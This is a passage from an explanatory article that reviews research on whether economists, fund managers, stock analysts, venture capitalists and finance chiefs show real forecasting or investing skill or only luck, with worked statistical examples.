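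Qu and colleagues warn that their results do not mean economists are unskilled. Nearly all of the economists beat the formula at something, and the average forecast is hard to beat because it contains everything they know. An economist who puts a new discovery into her forecast also improves the average, which makes it harder for her to beat. Qu and colleagues think that forecasters mostly see the same data and use similar methods, which leaves little room for anyone to be much better. They advise using the average instead of the forecaster with the best track record.

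The benchmark also depends on who is in the survey. If many bad forecasters took part, a competent one could beat the average easily. The researchers checked whether the worst firms had dropped out, leaving a stronger group whose average would be harder to beat, but the firms that left had been about as accurate as those that stayed.

### Whether a good year repeats

Forecasts made a year ahead should leave more room for judgement than forecasts made a week before the release. Michael Bryan and Linsey Molloy's *Mirror, Mirror, Who's the Best Forecaster of Them All?* (Cleveland Fed, 2007) examines year-ahead forecasts of American growth and inflation since 1983, taken from the Philadelphia Fed's Livingston Survey. The median forecast was within half a percentage point of actual growth in only seven of 23 years, and was wrong by more than two points in about a fifth of them. On that record,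 a forecast of 3.4% growth means that growth will probably be between 1% and 5.8%.

Bryan and Molloy then looked at the economists who had made at least six forecasts, 79 for growth and 74 for inflation. A forecaster who expected next year to be like this year would have beaten 53% of them on growth and 41% on inflation. Only 22 of the 79 beat the median on growth and 14 of the 74 on inflation, and their lead was too small to be statistically significant.

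Economists who did well in one year did no better than the others in the next. Of those in the more accurate half, 46.8% for one of the two variables and 48.7% for the other were in that half again the following year. Chance alone would give just over 49%. Economists who had been in the more accurate half four years in a row stayed there in only 35.3% and 27.6% of cases. Few economists can have had such a streak, so these low figures are probably mostly noise and not a sign that success made people worse.

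This test would miss modest skill, because a single year's forecast is a very short record. If the reliability of one year's accuracy were 0.1, about 53% of the economists in the better half one year would be in the better half again the next. Telling 53% from 50% takes about 1,500 pairs of consecutive forecasts, and even if all 79 economists had answered in all 23 years, they would barely have supplied that many.

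Another result in the same study suggests that the differences were partly real. Economists who were more accurate than their peers on growth also tended to be more accurate on inflation, with a correlation of 0.4. Some of this correlation could be shared luck, since someone who happens to expect a boom in a boom year may get both figures right. Some may also come from the weakest forecasters. Six economists were significantly worse than the rest, more than chance would produce, while only two were significantly better, about as many as chance would produce.

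### Bad forecasters are easier to find than good ones

Herman Stekler (1987) ranked 24 economic forecasting groups on their predictions for 1977 to 1982, but he used the wrong formula for the variance of his test. In *All Forecasters are Equal* (1990), Roy Batchelor corrected the formula, and the differences between the groups were no longer significant.

D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2010), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, had far more data. They used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968, and studied 309 people, mostly from business, with an average of 20 quarterly forecasts each. They divided each person's squared error by the average squared error of everyone who forecast that quarter, so that nobody was penalized for forecasting in turbulent times. A score of 1 was average, and lower scores were better.

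One test of whether luck could explain the differences between forecasters randomly reassigned each quarter's forecasts among the participants, and repeated this 1,000 times. Lower scores are better. In the real data, the person who did better than 95% of the others at forecasting current-quarter GDP scored 0.249, within the range of 0.156 to 0.326 that random reassignment usually produced for that position. The worst real forecaster scored 21.5, far above the usual range of 3.7 to 15.8 for the worst forecaster in the reassigned data.

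Some of the best scores belonged to people who had made a few lucky forecasts and left, so the researchers repeated the exercise with people who had made at least ten. The best of these did slightly better than luck would explain on two of the four kinds of forecast. But a few terrible forecasters raised the average error used to score everyone, which made the others look better. After removing the worst fifth, the researchers concluded that the remaining 80% had roughly equal ability.

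Their own figures make that conclusion doubtful. Even in the trimmed group, the forecaster a quarter of the way down the ranking scored better than the one at the same rank in at least 95% of the reshuffles, for all four kinds of forecast. On current-quarter GDP, for example, that forecaster scored 0.728, while reshuffling usually gave between 0.805 and 0.863. Scores below the middle tended to be worse than in the reshuffles. The real scores were therefore more spread out than luck would make them, as one would expect if ability varied somewhat throughout the group.

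Hounyo and Lahiri (2023), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better than Others?*, reanalysed the same survey with a different bootstrap and found convincing evidence that some forecasters really are better than others. They objected that reshuffling treats every forecast error as a separate event, even though a surprise such as an oil shock catches most economists at once and year-ahead forecasts made in successive quarters cover overlapping periods. Their method keeps these connections intact. Clements (2020), in *Are Some Forecasters’ Probability Assessments of Macro Variables Better Than Those of Others?*, also found lasting differences in economists' probability forecasts.

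The European evidence has shifted in the same direction. Aidan Meyler examined 20 years of the European Central Bank's survey and found nobody who was consistently and significantly better or worse than the others, as Central Banking's *ECB paper looks at professional inflation forecasters* reports. Rich and Tracy (2024), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, looked at the bank's survey again and did find lasting differences. They described each forecaster with a line:

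forecaster's error = α + β × average error of the group.

If forecasters were interchangeable, everyone would have an α of 0 and a β of 1, but the data were clearly inconsistent with this. Take someone with an α of 0.3 and a β of 0.7. When the average error is 0.5 points, this person's expected error is 0.65, which is worse than average. When times are hard and the average error is 2 points, it is 1.7, which is better than average. Rich and Tracy found some forecasters in the survey who were relatively good in calm periods and others who were relatively good in volatile ones. Each forecaster tended to show the same pattern for growth, inflation and unemployment.

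So the ranking of economists changes with the times, and someone who came top during ten quiet years may be a poor choice for a crisis. This also fits the Bloomberg results. Hounyo and Lahiri rejected the idea that all forecasters are equally good, whereas Qu and his co-authors asked the harder question of whether anyone beats the average of all the forecasts. Economists can differ in skill without any of them beating that average.

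### Recessions and famous calls

Economists have a poor record of predicting recessions. Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund compared growth forecasts with outcomes across many countries in the 1990s and found that private forecasters had missed nearly all the recessions a year ahead. He, Zidong An and João Tovar Jalles reached much the same conclusion in a 2018 study using data up to 2014. Forecasters usually recognised that a recession year would differ from other years, but they underestimated how bad it would be until the year was almost over.

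The most recent well-known mistake was in the other direction, when many economists expected an American recession in 2023 that did not arrive. In *Whassup with those economists who predicted a recession that then didn't happen?* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, the economist Steve Hanke explains his forecast. He and his co-author Greenwood use the quantity theory of money, which links growth and inflation to the amount of money in circulation. They assumed that the extra money created during the pandemic would run out and that a recession would begin in late 2023. Hanke says they did not change the model and their timing was off. If he means that the recession may still come, nobody can score the forecast, because every country eventually has a recession.

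Missing a recession is weaker evidence of incompetence than it seems. In a hypothetical country, growth averages 3% a year with a standard deviation of 2 points, and three economists each get a clue about next year's growth. The first two get clues that are off by 2 points in a typical year. The best forecast from such a clue is halfway between it and the 3% average, and the first economist, who is careful, makes that forecast. The second, who is bold, forecasts whatever the clue suggests. The third gets a clue that is off by only 1 point in a typical year and weighs it correctly against the average. The table shows how the three would do.

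| | Careful | Bold | Better informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error, in points | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Share of years in which she forecasts growth below −1% | 0.2% | 7.9% | 1.3% |
| Chance that she forecast growth below −1%, in a year when it was −3% | 16% | 84% | 84% |

Growth falls below −1% about once in 44 years, but the careful economist forecasts it only about once in 430 years. She will miss almost every slump, even though nobody with her information could make smaller errors on average. We would have to ask her for the probability of a recession, instead of a single figure for growth, to find out whether she had seen the danger.

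The bold economist does no better over the years than someone who always forecasts 3%, and more than four in five of her slump warnings are false alarms. But when a slump arrives, she is about five times as likely as the careful economist to have predicted it. If the two types are equally common, 84% of the economists who predicted the slump are bold.

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang (2010) found that economists in the Wall Street Journal's survey who had correctly predicted extreme outcomes were worse forecasters overall. An extreme outcome usually falls outside the range of sensible forecasts, so the people who predict it correctly tend to be those who habitually make extreme forecasts.

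The better-informed economist in the table is as likely to have called the slump as the bold one, so a single correct call can come from unusual knowledge as well as from recklessness. Which is more likely depends on how common each type is, and Denrell and Fang's result suggests that bold forecasters outnumber well-informed ones, at least in that survey. When a newspaper introduces someone as the economist who predicted the crash, the most useful thing to know is what they predicted in other years, because the bold economist's other forecasts will typically be off by 2 points and the better-informed economist's by less than 1.

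### Forecasts made for an audience

All these tests assume that economists publish what they expect, but economists may have reasons not to. David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum (1999) argued that forecasters gain from being right when others are wrong. Suppose that growth has a 40% chance of being 2.5%, and that 20 economists forecast 2.5%. If they are right and the press picks one of them at random to celebrate, each has a 2% chance of fame. An economist who is alone in forecasting zero growth, which has a 5% chance, has a 5% chance of fame, so she does better by publishing a number she does not believe. Other economists have argued that career worries push forecasters towards the consensus instead, since they are less likely to be fired for a mistake that everyone made. In either case, the published forecast leaves out some of what the forecaster knows.

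Some evidence suggests that economists exaggerate their forecasts. Owen Lamont found in Business Week's annual survey that economists who owned their own firms, and so gained most from publicity, made more extreme forecasts, and that forecasters moved further from the consensus as they got older. In *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, Mitchell and Pearce (2004) tested both findings on the Wall Street Journal's panel from 1982 to 2002. The newspaper printed economists' names and employers beside their forecasts. Independent forecasters again made more extreme predictions than those at financial institutions, but Mitchell and Pearce found no effect of age.

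Mitchell and Pearce also found that most of the panel forecast interest rates and the dollar-yen exchange rate less accurately than a random walk model, which in practice predicts no change. Beating that benchmark may be impossible in an efficient market, but anyone can match it by using today's rate as the forecast. Economists who do worse are either overrating their own insight or aiming at something other than accuracy.

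Publicity cannot be the whole explanation, because economists also do badly in anonymous surveys. The Cleveland Fed study found hardly anyone better than the median in the Livingston Survey, which does not name its respondents. The European Central Bank's survey is anonymous too. But anonymity may not remove the motive entirely. In the Livingston data, Jordi Pons-Novell (2003) found that investment bankers appeared to seek attention, while economists at non-financial companies stayed near the consensus. Perhaps forecasters send the survey the same figures they have already given their clients or bosses.

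The motive matters little to someone who only wants a forecast, because averaging forecasts cancels out exaggerations in opposite directions, but it matters more to a company deciding whether to hire the economist. In the example above, the bold economist's clue is as good as the careful one's, and moving her forecasts halfway to 3% makes them just as accurate. An employer with her full record can estimate how much she exaggerates and correct for it, or ask her for private forecasts and pay her for accuracy.

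## Fund managers, stock analysts and venture capitalists

Investors leave better records for judging skill than economists do. A fund reports its return every month, often for decades, and it can be compared with an index fund, which holds the shares in a market index without trying to pick winners. The index fund is a realistic benchmark because clients could have bought it instead.

Alfred Cowles, an American businessman turned economist, ran the first large test. He followed some 7,500 share recommendations that 16 financial services made between 1928 and 1932, and found that they returned 1.43 percentage points a year less than the average share. He also drew cards at random to see what guesswork would have achieved. *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026) quotes his 1933 conclusion that the best individual records "more probably were results of chance". Researchers now use computers to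 simulate guesswork.

### Why most funds trail the market

S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company behind the S&P 500 index, reports twice a year how many funds beat their index. In 2025, 79% of American funds that pick shares in large companies did worse than the S&P 500. In the first half of 2026, 67% did worse, according to *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio). There were only three years out of 25 in which most of these funds beat the index.

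These figures are weaker evidence about skill than they seem. Investors who hold the whole market earn the market's return before costs, so those who pick shares must also earn it, as a group, before costs. One share-picker's gain over the market is therefore matched by others' losses relative to it, and after costs the group must fall behind. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, call this equilibrium accounting. It would hold even if every share-picker were brilliant.

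Fund researchers usually measure performance by alpha, the part of a fund's return that a passive mixture of investments with similar characteristics would not have earned. The version that Fama and French mainly use is

return above the safe rate = alpha + b × (market return above the safe rate) + s × (small companies' return − large companies') + h × (cheap companies' return − expensive ones') + chance.

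Because of the s term, a fund that holds small companies gets no credit for a year when small companies in general did well. A second version also removes the effect of momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising.

From 1984 to 2006, American share-picking funds as a group had an alpha of 0.13% a year before expenses and −0.81% after them. Market movements explained 99% of the variation in their combined monthly return, so together the funds held something very close to the market and charged investors for it. Some funds could still have been skilled if others were bad enough to offset them.

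### A world of funds without skill

Fama and French looked for skilled funds by working out how 3,156 funds would perform if none had any skill. They first estimated each fund's alpha and subtracted it from every month of the fund's returns, so a fund that had beaten its benchmark by 0.3 percentage points a month lost 0.3 points from each month. The adjusted returns varied as much as before, but the fund's true alpha was now exactly zero.

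Next they drew 273 months at random from the 273 months in their data, so that some months came up more than once and others not at all, and estimated every fund's alpha again from that sample. Any alpha that appeared was luck. They used the same months for every fund, because funds that own similar shares tend to have good or bad luck at the same time. After 10,000 repetitions they knew what the best, middling and worst records look like when nobody has skill.

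They compared t-statistics rather than alphas, since a fund with a short history or volatile returns can easily have a huge alpha by chance. The table gives the results for all 3,156 funds. The 95th percentile is the t-statistic that 5% of funds exceed.

| Percentile of funds | Luck alone | Actual, after expenses | Actual, before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 50th | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
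| 90th | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After expenses, real funds did worse at almost every rank than simulated funds that beat or trailed the benchmark only by luck. Fama and French generously assumed that every simulated fund had just enough skill to earn back its costs. Real funds around the 90th percentile had beaten the benchmark by more than 3.3% a year over their lifetimes, but in about 90% of the simulations the fund at that rank did better. Only the top 2% or 3% of real funds matched the simulated ones, and even they fell slightly short when the formula included momentum. Fama and French concluded that buying the top 3% of past winners would probably have been about as good as buying a cheap index fund.

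Before expenses, however, the real records are more spread out at both ends than luck alone would produce, so some managers add value and others destroy it. The 95th percentile of the real records was higher than the simulated one in 92% of simulations.

To estimate how much skill there was, Fama and French reran the simulations, giving each fund a true alpha drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. A standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points a year reproduced the real results best. On that estimate, about one fund in six has a true alpha above 1.25% a year before expenses, and about one in 43 has a true alpha above 2.5%.

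That amount of skill is small compared with the typical error in a fund's estimated alpha over its whole life, which was 3.4 points a year. The reliability of the estimate is therefore 1.25² / (1.25² + 3.4²), or about 12%. At that reliability, a fund that has beaten its benchmark by 5 points a year before expenses is likely to be about 0.6 points better than average, which is less than the average fund's expenses of about 1.3 points. Roughly 15% of funds would have had enough skill to cover those expenses, but a client would have had great trouble finding them.

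Fama and French's simulation has a flaw that makes skill harder to detect. It includes funds with as few as eight months of returns. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, show that for a fund with 23 months of returns, a random draw may contain as few as 11 months or as many as about 42. With only 11 months, a large t-statistic can easily arise by chance, and draws with extra months do not offset this. The simulated lucky funds therefore look too good, and skilled funds fail to stand out from them.

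Robert Kosowski and three colleagues published a rival method in 2006 that redraws each fund's months separately, and they found that a substantial share of funds have skill. When Harvey and Liu tested this method on artificial funds with no skill, it produced evidence of skill far too often. They also repaired the Fama and French method, for example by leaving out funds with fewer than 60 months of returns, and found evidence for skill that fell between the results of the two original methods.

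### Counting the skilled funds

To estimate how many funds are skilled, Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, sorted 2,076 American funds into three groups by their true alpha after costs, using data from 1975 to 2006. "Unskilled" funds earn too little to cover their costs, "zero-alpha" funds earn just enough, and "skilled" funds earn more than enough.

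The method uses each fund's p-value, which is the chance that a zero-alpha fund would by luck have a record at least as far from zero in either direction. The p-values of zero-alpha funds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of skilled and unskilled funds should cluster near 0. So one can count the funds with p-values above 0.5, assume they all have zero alpha, and double the count to estimate the total number of zero-alpha funds.

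Suppose an estimated 750 of 1,000 funds do well or badly only by luck. In a test at the 10% significance level, about 38 of those 750 will look good and about 38 will look bad. If 56 of the 1,000 funds look good, about 18 of them are really skilled.

On the real data, the method classed 75.4% of funds as zero-alpha, 24.0% as unskilled and 0.6% as skilled. The skilled proportion was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it had been 14.4% in early 1990. Before expenses, 9.6% of funds had a positive alpha, so some managers could pick shares well, but their companies charged clients for all of the benefit.

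Barras and colleagues did find some skill that an investor could have used. Over five-year periods, 2.4% of funds were skilled, and they ranked at the very top. Each year from 1980 to 2006, the researchers picked funds from the top of the rankings, choosing fewer when their method suggested that many were merely lucky. These funds earned an alpha of 1.45% a year.

People have often cited the 0.6% as evidence that hardly any fund manager is skilled. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, think the method could not have found most of the skilled ones, because it wrongly assumes that skilled funds have p-values near 0. Suppose a fund has a true alpha of 2% a year, which is a lot, and its alpha is estimated with a standard error of 2 percentage points. Its t-statistic will be about 1 on average, and its p-value will have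 a 32.5% chance of being above 0.5. After the doubling, the method counts 65% of such funds as having no alpha.

Their simulations, which used realistic fund histories, gave the same 65%. The figure was 90% for funds with a true alpha of 1%, and still 30% for those with 3.5%. The original researchers had tested their method on artificial funds with 384 months of returns, but real funds average about 150. Adding more funds does not help because each fund's record is too short, and even 200 years of data might not be enough.

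They also point out an inconsistency in the original results. If 75% of funds just cover their expenses, which average about 1% a year, then at least 75% must have a positive alpha before expenses, but the method had found only about 10%.

In their reply, *Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance*, Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2020) reproduced the criticism and argued that more reasonable settings would make the bias much smaller. With data up to 2018, they found that the method misclassified 32% of funds with a true alpha of 2%, instead of 65%. They agree that anyone who uses it on small samples should first check how well it works there. Because the method still misses about a third of funds with an edge that large, the 0.6% is better read as a lower bound than as a count.

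How much this matters depends on whether an investor loses more by hiring an unskilled manager or by passing over a skilled one. *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics* (2020) sets the standard of proof according to how the investor weighs these two mistakes. It, too, finds that current methods have too little statistical power to detect managers who outperform.

### Skill measured in dollars

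All the tests so far measure skill by percentage return. Berk and van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring skill in the mutual fund industry*, think it should be measured by the money a manager makes beyond the benchmark. Their best example is Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. In his first five years the fund beat its benchmark by 2% a month before fees, on assets of about $40 million. In his last five years it beat the benchmark by only 0.2% a month, but on assets of over $10 billion. The money he made beyond the benchmark therefore rose from less than $1 million a month to more than $20 million, although the fall in his percentage return might suggest that he had been lucky at first.

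The explanation comes from a 2004 model by Jonathan Berk and Richard Green. Good ideas are limited, so a manager with more money has to either buy more of each share, which pushes up its price, or turn to worse ideas. Suppose a fund would earn an alpha of 3% a year before fees on its first dollar, and that this falls by 1 percentage point for every $100 million it manages. If the fund charges 1%, clients gain by putting in money until it reaches $200 million, when its alpha before fees has fallen to 1% and they do no better than in an index fund. A more skilled manager, with an alpha of 6% on the first dollar, will attract $500 million before alpha falls to 1%. Both funds then have an alpha of 1% before fees and zero after them, but the first manager earns $2 million a year in fees and the second earns $5 million.

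If the model is right, alpha after fees shows whether clients have put in too much money or too little, and reveals nothing about the manager. Berk and van Binsbergen therefore measure

value added = size of the fund × (return before fees − benchmark return).

They applied this to nearly 6,000 funds between 1977 and 2011, including funds that held foreign shares, which earlier researchers had usually left out. Their benchmark was the index funds that the investment company Vanguard was selling at the time. The average fund added $3.2 million a year, in 2000 dollars. About half of that came from the cheap diversification that an index fund also provides, and the rest came from choosing shares and timing purchases.

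Funds varied enormously around the average. The median fund lost $20,000 a month, while the top 1% added more than $7.8 million a month. Only 43% of funds had added any value, but they managed most of the money.

The best evidence that these differences reflect skill is that they last. Berk and van Binsbergen ranked funds by how confident one could be that their past value added was above zero, then counted how often the top tenth later beat the bottom tenth. The differences persisted for as long as ten years. A manager's current fee income also predicted future value added better than past value added did, so clients seem to have known something about their managers that was not in the performance figures.

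Fama and French reject most of the underlying model's predictions. The model implies that clients of active funds do as well as they would in index funds, but in Fama and French's data they did worse. It also implies that active investors as a whole gain before costs, which equilibrium accounting rules out. The second objection is weaker in practice, because funds are only some of the active investors and could be gaining at the expense of private individuals.

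Estimates of fund performance depend on the benchmark. Fama and French compare funds with portfolios of small and cheap companies that ordinary people could not buy as index funds until the 1990s. When the benchmark is instead the Vanguard funds on sale at the time, the average client's shortfall almost disappears. The client earns 0.03% a month more than the benchmark or 0.01% less, depending on whether large funds get more weight.

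Barras, Gagliardini and Scaillet (2022), in *Skill, Scale, and Value Creation in the Mutual Fund Industry*, estimated each American share fund's edge on its first dollar and how quickly that edge shrinks as the fund grows. In data from 1975 to 2019, 83.1% of funds had a positive edge on the first dollar, and the average edge was 3.0% a year. The funds with the best ideas also lost their edge fastest as they grew. Correcting for estimation error raised the estimated share of funds that add value from 43% to 60%. Even so, 62.9% of funds returned less than the benchmark after fees, possibly because clients overrate their managers and invest too much.

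So most fund managers may well be skilled while most of their clients would be better off in an index fund. These results are also only indirect evidence about individual managers, because a fund's value added includes the work of its analysts and traders. Berk and van Binsbergen say they have no direct evidence that it comes from human talent alone.

### Do winning funds keep winning?

S&P Dow Jones Indices publishes a yearly scorecard on whether funds' performance persists. The latest, *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues (May 2026), reports that none of the 164 large-company funds in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there in each of the next four years. This is weak evidence that the managers lacked skill, because luck alone would have kept an average of only 0.6 funds there. The chance of a fund staying in the top quarter four more times by luck is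 one in 256.

The figures for the top half are more informative. If only chance were at work, 6.25% of top-half funds would stay there for four more years. Of 334 large-company funds, 4.5% did, six fewer funds than expected. Among all American share funds, 7.9% did.

Of the large-company funds in the top quarter in 2023, 29% were still there in both 2024 and 2025, compared with about 6% expected by luck. In the previous year's scorecard, the same measure was 0%. Managers' abilities do not change that fast, so a more likely reason is that many funds own similar shares and therefore rise together while those shares are in favour and fall together afterwards.

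The reversal was clearest among small-company funds. Of those in the top quarter for 2016 to 2020, 58% were in the bottom quarter for 2021 to 2025. Of the 113 funds in the bottom quarter for the first period, none was there in the second and 31% were in the top quarter. If luck had affected each fund separately, both groups would have spread evenly across the quarters. The pattern looks like a reversal in how well a whole style of investing performed, which would outweigh any skill the individual managers had.

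According to the scorecard's summary, far fewer than half of the funds in the top half over one five-year period were there again in the next. For large-company funds the figure was 39.6%, but another 25% had closed, merged or changed their style by then. Of the funds that remained, 53% were in the top half. Performance persists more among bond funds. Of 38 high-yield bond funds in the top quarter, 18 stayed there in the next five years, compared with the nine or ten expected by luck. In Canada, a quarter or fewer of the best share funds repeated in categories such as American and global shares, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Canada Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*.

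S&P earns fees from index funds that use its indices, so it has a commercial interest in these results, but it accounts properly for failed funds. Ganti explains that it starts with all the funds that existed at the beginning of a period and counts those that closed or merged as having failed to beat the index. This matters because 23% of the American share funds in the bottom quarter closed or merged within five years, compared with 10% of those in the top quarter. The twenty-year records of funds on sale today are therefore mostly those of survivors.

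If Berk and van Binsbergen are right, even a gifted manager's lead in percentage returns should fade as new clients invest, so weak persistence in those returns is poor evidence against skill. But clients receive only the percentage return, so weak persistence still gives them good reason to think they are unlikely to benefit from picking last year's winner.

### Stock analysts

Analysts at banks and brokers study companies, forecast their earnings and advise clients to buy or sell the shares. In a 2020 study of these recommendations, Alan Crane and Kevin Crotty concluded that most analysts are skilled. They modelled the analysts as a mixture of better and worse types and measured how share prices moved, relative to a benchmark, after an analyst changed a recommendation. On average, recommendation changes by both types earned positive returns. However, clients act on the advice, so part of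 a price rise may be due to the recommendation itself rather than to the analyst being right about the company.

Earnings forecasts avoid this problem, because a recommendation to buy a company's shares has little effect on its profits that year. Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026), in *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, examined about 460,000 such forecasts by 2,810 analysts of American companies between 2012 and 2019. The analysts were too optimistic on average, but less so as the earnings announcement approached.

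The researchers divided each forecast's error by the actual earnings and averaged the results for each analyst. They then grouped the errors by company, year and time before the earnings announcement, and randomly reassigned the errors in each group among the same analysts. The real averages were similar to the reshuffled ones. The most accurate analysts were, if anything, slightly less accurate than the luckiest analysts in the reshuffled data.

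The two studies seem to contradict each other because they use different benchmarks. Reshuffling errors can show only whether some analysts are better than others, whereas Crane and Crotty asked whether following analysts beats the market, which could be true of every analyst at once.

Scoring forecasts by percentage error may hide real differences in skill between analysts. An analyst who forecasts earnings of ten cents a share for a company that earns one cent is wrong by 900%, while one who forecasts $5.50 for a company that earns $5 is wrong by only 10%. A few companies with tiny profits can therefore determine an analyst's average error, and which analysts cover those companies in a bad year is mostly luck.

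### Random portfolios of start-ups

The study by Knicker and colleagues mainly covers venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies. Most of these companies return little and a few return a fortune, so luck alone can produce spectacular results, which makes them weaker evidence of skill than they would be if returns followed a bell curve. Venture capitalists also have no index fund to be measured against, so the researchers built a benchmark by generating 1,000 random portfolios for each investor.

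Their data came from Crunchbase, a database of publicly announced investments, and covered companies founded between 2010 and 2022. They counted 26,522 start-ups and 8,249 investors who had made at least two investments. (The number of start-ups adds up three stages of funding, so a company that raised money several times may appear more than once.)

Since start-ups rarely publish what they are worth, the researchers scored each investment by

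multiple = money raised in the next funding round / money raised in this round.

A company that raised $2 million and then $10 million scores 5, and one that raised nothing more within three years scores 0. An investor's score is the average over the companies in the portfolio. The mean score was 1.78 for start-ups and 1.47 for investors, and about 18% of portfolios scored 0 because none of their companies raised money again.

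To build a random portfolio, the researchers replaced each of an investor's deals with one drawn at random from the same year, industry and region. An investor who had backed three Californian health companies in 2016 and two European software companies in 2018 got three random Californian health deals from 2016 and two random European software deals from 2018.

The real portfolios performed almost the same as the random ones. Investors reached high multiples, such as 5 or above, no more often than would be expected by chance. They had slightly fewer very poor portfolios, and the share that scored 0 was about 2 percentage points lower. This difference was statistically detectable, but the zeros are the least reliable scores in the data.

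The researchers also compared each investor with the random portfolio of the same rank. The best of several thousand random portfolios will have done very well by luck, so the best real investor has to beat that portfolio, not the average one, to stand out. None of the top investors beat their random counterparts, and most did somewhat worse.

This comparison with random portfolios can't detect some kinds of skill. The random portfolios match the investor's by year, industry and region, so an investor who saw before everyone else that a new industry was about to take off gets no credit for it, because her random portfolios are in the same industry and do just as well. They also consist of companies that other venture capitalists chose, so the comparison would miss any skill the whole profession has at turning away hopeless start-ups.

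The scores are also crude. A founder may raise less money next time because the business is doing well, so money raised is a poor measure of an investor's return. A start-up that becomes profitable and needs no more money scores 0, the same as one that went bankrupt. Every company in a portfolio counts equally, although investors put far more money into some than into others.

Finally, the comparison could miss a good deal of skill even with perfect data. Suppose that each investor makes ten investments, and that each investment has a 5% chance of being a big winner for most investors and a 7% chance for a skilled tenth. The skilled investors are then about two and a half times as likely as the others to have three or more big winners. But among 8,249 investors, about 109 would have that many, compared with about 106 expected from the random portfolios, which draw on everybody's choices.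 That difference would be too small to detect in the data.

Knicker and colleagues accept many of these limits and say that their results do not prove that individual managers lack skill.

### Success that brings better deals

Other researchers have looked at whether the same investors keep succeeding, and most find that they do. Arthur Korteweg and Morten Sørensen (2017) studied private equity firms, including venture capitalists, which raise a new fund every few years. A firm's successive funds often overlap, so they share the same good and bad years, which can make performance look persistent. After removing this effect, they estimated that firms in the top quarter can expect to earn 7 to 8 percentage points a year more than firms in the bottom quarter, a much larger gap than any found in research on ordinary funds. But any one fund's results are so noisy that a client would still struggle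 to identify the good firms.

Korteweg and Sørensen's finding is compatible with the random-portfolio results because they count everything that makes a firm's returns last, including skill at choosing industries, whereas Knicker and colleagues first remove the effects of industry, year and region.

They may remove something important. Paul Gompers and three colleagues (2010) found that venture-backed founders who had taken one company public had about a 30% chance of doing so with the next, compared with roughly 20% for first-time founders and those who had failed before. Much of the difference came from starting in the right industry in the right year, and founders who had done this once tended to do it again. So timing may be a skill, at least for founders. But Gompers and his colleagues also thought that past success itself helps, because suppliers and customers are more willing to commit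 to someone who has already succeeded.

Ramana Nanda, Sampsa Samila and Olav Sorenson (2020) found a similar pattern among investors, but with skill playing a smaller part. Each additional company that went public among a venture capital firm's first ten investments predicted a rate of public listings up to 8% higher among its later investments, although the effect faded over time. The early successes came largely from investing in the right places at the right times, and the successful firms were no better at choosing places and times afterwards. They did get different deals, moving into later funding rounds, where companies are less likely to fail, and investing alongside more partners.

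Successful venture capital firms probably keep succeeding because founders want well-known backers. A firm that gets lucky early is then offered better companies, so it keeps succeeding even if its judgement is no better than anyone else's. In that case, persistent success, the usual test for skill, would give the wrong answer. One way around this problem is to have investors rate start-ups before the results are known, in a setting where a good reputation doesn't give them better start-ups to choose from.

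A pension fund choosing a venture capital firm benefits from good deals whether they come from the partners' skill or the firm's reputation, as long as they keep coming. The difference matters much more to a rival firm that wants to hire one of the partners, because the reputation may stay with the old firm.

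## Executives' forecasts of markets and of their own sales

Executives forecast next year's sales in every budget, but most of these forecasts stay inside the company, and those that listed companies publish may be meant to please investors. Researchers have therefore surveyed executives every few months and compared their forecasts with the results. The surveys have asked about the stock market, where executives have no inside knowledge, and about their own companies' sales, which they should know more about than anyone else.

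### Finance chiefs and the stock market

For many years, researchers at Duke University have asked the finance chiefs of American companies every quarter what the S&P 500 will return over the next year. Each one gives a best guess, a low figure that the return has a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that it has a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The return should therefore land between the low and high figures 80% of the time. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, scored 13,346 of these forecasts from 2001 to 2011 and found that it did so 36.3% of the time.

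Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), who followed the same survey for longer, found in *The Persistence of Miscalibration* that the average forecast and the average return were both 5.0%. The ranges, however, were too narrow. A finance chief who expected 5% might give a range from −2% to 12%, which is about as wide as the average one. Yearly returns in those years had a standard deviation of 17.1 points. If they follow a bell curve centred on 5%, a return has about a 32% chance of landing in that range. To cover 80% of returns, the range would have to run from −17% to 27%.

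Overprecision is psychologists' term for this habit of stating ranges that are too narrow. It differs from optimism, because people can be right on average and still be far too sure of each forecast.

Finance chiefs could have avoided setting their forecast ranges too narrow without any insight into the market, by looking up the spread of past returns and using that. The middle 80% of one-year returns between 1950 and 2018 spanned 40.6 percentage points, but only 3.5% of the forecasts had ranges that wide.

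The 13,346 forecasts are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Everyone in a survey forecasts the same return, and surveys a quarter apart cover mostly the same months, so the forecasts amount to about ten separate tests. Some of those years were also extremely unusual, and none of the 280 finance chiefs who answered in early 2008 gave a range that included the crash that followed. But even in the calmest quarters, only 59% of the ranges included the return. When Boutros and colleagues added the surveys from late 2011 to 2017, only 24% of the ranges from those years did. Usually only 5% to 8% of the finance chiefs whom the researchers contact reply, and those who don't may be more or less sure of themselves than those who do.

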